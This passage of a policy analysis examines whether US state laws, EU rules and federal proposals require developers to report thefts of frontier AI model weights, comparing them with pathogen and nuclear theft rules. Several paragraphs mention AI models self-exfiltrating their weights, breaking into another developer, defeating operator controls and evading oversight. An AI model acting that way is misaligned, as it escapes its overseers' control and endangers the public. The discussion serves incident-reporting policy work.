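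The right defences depend on what the model can do. If it is good at hacking, the developer can use the original to search hospital and bank software for weaknesses the thief's copy would find, so the owners can fix them first. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, health authorities could alert laboratories and ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. Much of this is possible in 83 days, but two days would allow little more than a warning.

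Cal OES has limited powers to respond to a reported theft. SB 53 lets it review reports and pass them to other public bodies, but not demand more information, investigate developers or order them to act. The law also provides no procedure for warning other companies. Cal OES has a general role in emergencies, and its California Cybersecurity Integration Center shares cyber warnings with public bodies and businesses. Cal OES could circulate an alert through the center without naming the developer, but it would need the police, the Attorney General or the FBI to investigate. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports kept inside a state agency with limited authority impose most of the burden of reporting but bring little of the benefit. They expect the federal government to take the lead where national security is at stake.

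The AI Office can put much more pressure on the developer, through requests for information, evaluations of the model and fines. But it has no police powers, and a recall would remove the model from sale without affecting the thief's copy. It would need help from national authorities to prepare hospitals or laboratories. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. Other developers might therefore hear nothing unless the AI Office or the victim decided to tell them.

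The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires each large developer to give the state's new AI oversight office three named contacts. If the office knew about a theft, it could use that list to warn all the developers within an hour.

### The case against early reporting

A broad duty could produce more reports than a small office can read. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that SB 53 would regulate. If each reported three cases of suspicious access a week, the state would receive 780 reports a year. At half a working day each, reading them would take 390 working days, which is more than one person works in a year. Staffing that low is realistic, since New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight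 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A report of a real theft could sit unread among the false alarms, and the developer could still say it had told the authorities.

A narrower duty is also difficult to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework and compares the difficulty of defining "critical safety incident" to the problems with the 2022 law on infrastructure cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report.

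The reports would be worth stealing because they would describe how intruders got into each leading laboratory, which would save the next attacker a great deal of work. A state office may be easier to break into than the laboratories, and every state that adopted the same duty would hold another copy. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report, which shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies would therefore have good reason to let their lawyers write the reports, which might then be too vague to help anyone.

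Reporting a theft can also harm the investigation. If an engineer has a copy of the weights at home and doesn't know his employer suspects him, a leak about the report may lead him to destroy the evidence or pass the weights on. The report is also due when the security team is busiest, perhaps while an intruder is still inside the network.

Above all, a report does not bring the weights back, and an opponent could reasonably argue that the money spent on reporting would be better spent on preventing theft. A duty to report a theft once it is discovered may even weaken security, since a company can avoid the duty by not looking for intruders. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger with risk assessments. If an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for it, developers have a reason to skip it or do it badly.

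### Severity filters and confidential notices

Most of these objections apply to suspected access rather than confirmed theft. A rule could require a report only if someone has copied the weights, or has gained access to them in storage and the developer cannot rule out copying. It could also exempt models no more capable than public ones. Under such a rule, five companies would file very few reports.

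Some rough figures show how much depends on such a filter. Suppose that each report costs $50,000 in staff time, that a theft has a 1% chance of leading to a $1 billion loss, and that early notice prevents one in ten of those losses. The expected benefit is $1 million per theft:

$1 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 = $1 million

The duty breaks even at 20 reports for every real theft, when the cost is also $1 million, but at 780 reports it costs $39 million. These figures are invented, and a worse possible catastrophe would justify many more false alarms, but a filter would still make the duty cheaper.

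Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and a full report later when fast reporting would interfere with the response to an event. In a theft, the notice could give the date, the model and whether the intruder still had access, but leave out the weakness the intruder used. This would take the security team little time, and officials would not have to store details that could help other attackers. If officials needed the technical details to warn other developers, they could ask for them in a separate, more secure exchange.

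California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but doesn't protect them from hackers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states, which could at least spare each state from building its own. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It would be enough to stop authorities from using the report itself as evidence against the company, since excusing poor security altogether would go too far.

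The concern about investigations is mainly a reason to keep the report secret and to let the police postpone any public announcement. The police would struggle to investigate a theft that nobody had reported to them. A separate rule is needed to counter the incentive not to look for intruders. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and a duty to keep and check storage logs would make it harder for a company to benefit from not knowing about a theft.

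A small oversight office can grow if it has funding. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office could hire more people as its work increases without depending entirely on the state budget.

### Dangerous pathogens and nuclear material

American law already requires early reports of theft in two fields where a stolen item could kill many people. Federal rules require a laboratory to immediately report the theft or loss of any "select agent", a category of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes the Ebola virus and ricin. The laboratory must report even if it has recovered the material or identified the thief. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required companies that hold at least a gram of plutonium or of certain kinds of uranium to report theft within an hour.

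| What someone has stolen | Must anyone be hurt first? | First deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pathogens and toxins | No | Immediately, then a written form within 7 days | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or Department of Agriculture, and the police |
| Nuclear material | No; attempted theft also counts | 1 hour | NRC |
| Weights, under the EU's Code | No | 5 days | AI Office |
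| Weights, under SB 53 | Yes | 15 days after discovering that the theft has hurt someone | Cal OES |

The rules on reporting stolen pathogens and materials cover only those the government has already judged dangerous enough to list, and they exempt small amounts of some toxins. A similar rule for weights could cover only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests.

Nuclear material is easier to recover than weights. Detectors can sometimes find plutonium, and a thief who has used it up has none left. Pathogens are more like weights, because a thief can grow more from a small sample and nobody can be sure of recovering all of it. Regulators still find reports of stolen pathogens useful, because the reports help them warn hospitals and find the thief. An authority could likewise use a report of stolen weights to warn those at risk and look for the thief.

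The pathogen rules, like any rule on weights, fail if nobody notices the theft. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the spores came from a flask at an army laboratory and that a researcher with authorized access had taken them, though some scientists dispute this. If the FBI is right, nobody had noticed the loss, so even an immediate deadline would have produced no report. An inventory check is even less likely to reveal the theft of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

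The comparison also fails in other ways. A rival could steal weights simply to sell a cheaper chatbot, whereas hardly anyone steals plutonium for a harmless commercial use. A laboratory needs the government's permission to hold a listed pathogen, and inspectors visit it, but developers need no comparable licence for their weights. The agencies that receive pathogen and nuclear reports also have specialists who know what the stolen material can do. If lawmakers copied those agencies' deadlines without giving an AI authority similar staff, it would receive reports quickly but respond to them slowly.

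### New York and Illinois

New York came close to requiring early reports. The RAISE Act, as the Legislature passed it in June 2025, listed the theft, unauthorized access or "escape" of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The event counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A summary from the New York State Senate gave the example of a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model. The evidence requirement was sensible because it would have covered a leading model in criminal hands but probably not an obsolete one that a student had copied. A company could still have argued that a theft alone was not evidence of increased risk.

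Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. The amendment, S. 8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service. It repealed the original text and replaced the definition with California's. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a theft will meet that definition only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

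The company will then have 72 hours to report from when it determines or reasonably believes that such an incident has occurred. In the hospital case, where the company learns of the link to the injury on day 150, the New York report would be due on day 153. That is 12 days before California's and 32 days after the attack. The original text would probably have required the report by day 36, so the amendment delayed it by 117 days.

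The amended act still leaves one possible route to early reporting. Section 1429 authorizes the oversight office to make rules implementing the act, and provides that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could rely on this provision to require developers to report thefts that have not injured anyone. A developer would probably object that an agency cannot restore by regulation what the Legislature removed, and that being allowed to consider a requirement does not authorize the office to impose it. The objection is serious, but the section would have little purpose if the office could never ask for more than the act already requires.

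Illinois has adopted the same injury condition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the first chamber passed, gives developers 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. Arnold and Llerena, writing after the signing, confirm that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

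Illinois might still learn of some thefts through audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their published safety practices, including those that protect unreleased weights. An auditor who found that a thief had defeated those protections might report this as a material deviation from the practices. But the state would receive the report with the company's redactions, perhaps a year after the theft.

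### Proposals to change California's law

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, but its request would not make an ordinary theft of weights reportable. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines such incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the break-in at Hugging Face well, but it doesn't fit a hacker's theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the victim is the developer and the model has done nothing.

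OpenAI's proposal would cover one unusual kind of theft, in which an AI model steals another developer's weights. If an OpenAI model broke into Anthropic and copied Claude's weights, OpenAI would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The proposal would probably not apply if the model copied its own weights to a server it had rented, because that might not compromise anyone else's information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls. This could make self-exfiltration less likely, but it would not require developers to report it.

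The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, is mainly a guide to implementing the law as it stands. Ziosi and her co-writers ask for sufficient information on serious incidents, and their summary describes the sorting of incoming reports as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. The summary does not propose removing the injury condition. Better sorting would make a broader reporting duty more practical, but Cal OES can't create that duty by implementing SB 53 well. Michael Chen, one of the co-writers, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge for the task.

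California's official recommendations of 18 November are more ambitious but leave open whether theft would be reportable. They stem from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued in September after reports of attempted bioweapons and of AI agents defeating security controls. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces a recommendation to "expand safety incident reporting" without specifying which incidents the state would add. The expansion could cover stolen weights or be limited to models that escape from tests.

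The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. A timely order might stop a model that was copying itself, but it would not affect a copy that had already been stolen. Independent testing during training could help more if the testers examined how the company protected its weights.

Any change to the injury condition has to go through the Legislature, because the condition is in the statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators could make theft reportable by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the category on weights, but the category would then also cover every trivial case of unauthorized access. It would be better to follow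 New York's original requirement of evidence of increased risk, particularly if the new text stated that copying a leading closed model is normally such evidence.

### Federal rules and the future of state laws

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their models break out. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the group gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of working out how developers should report breaches and hacks. That process could cover stolen weights even when no one has been hurt, but a developer that refused to use it might not be breaking any law.

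Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October on what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat its operator's controls. These incidents count even if no one outside the company is affected. A model copying its own weights without permission would fit this definition, but theft by a hacker would not, because the guidance treats an attack on a company's information as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

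The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026), a draft congressional bill dated 23 June, lists unauthorized access and theft among the incidents developers would have to report, along with attempts by a model to evade human oversight. If Congress required developers to report the theft of weights whether or not anyone had been injured, it would create a duty that none of the three state laws contains.

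Other federal proposals could block the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in September 2025, would stop states from enforcing many AI laws for five years. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

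The three state laws require almost no early warning of theft, so the public would lose little of it if they were displaced. But displacing them would prevent California and New York from adding such a requirement. Congress could also make SB 53 the national standard, which would extend the injury condition to the whole country. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Enforcement would remain a problem for thefts even if Congress dropped the injury condition.

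A federal reporting rule could also replace state reports without abolishing the state laws. California and New York both allow their offices to accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule. In New York, developers that use this option must send the state office a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. If Congress made theft reportable before anyone was hurt, and New York accepted the federal rule, the state could receive early notice without amending its own definition.
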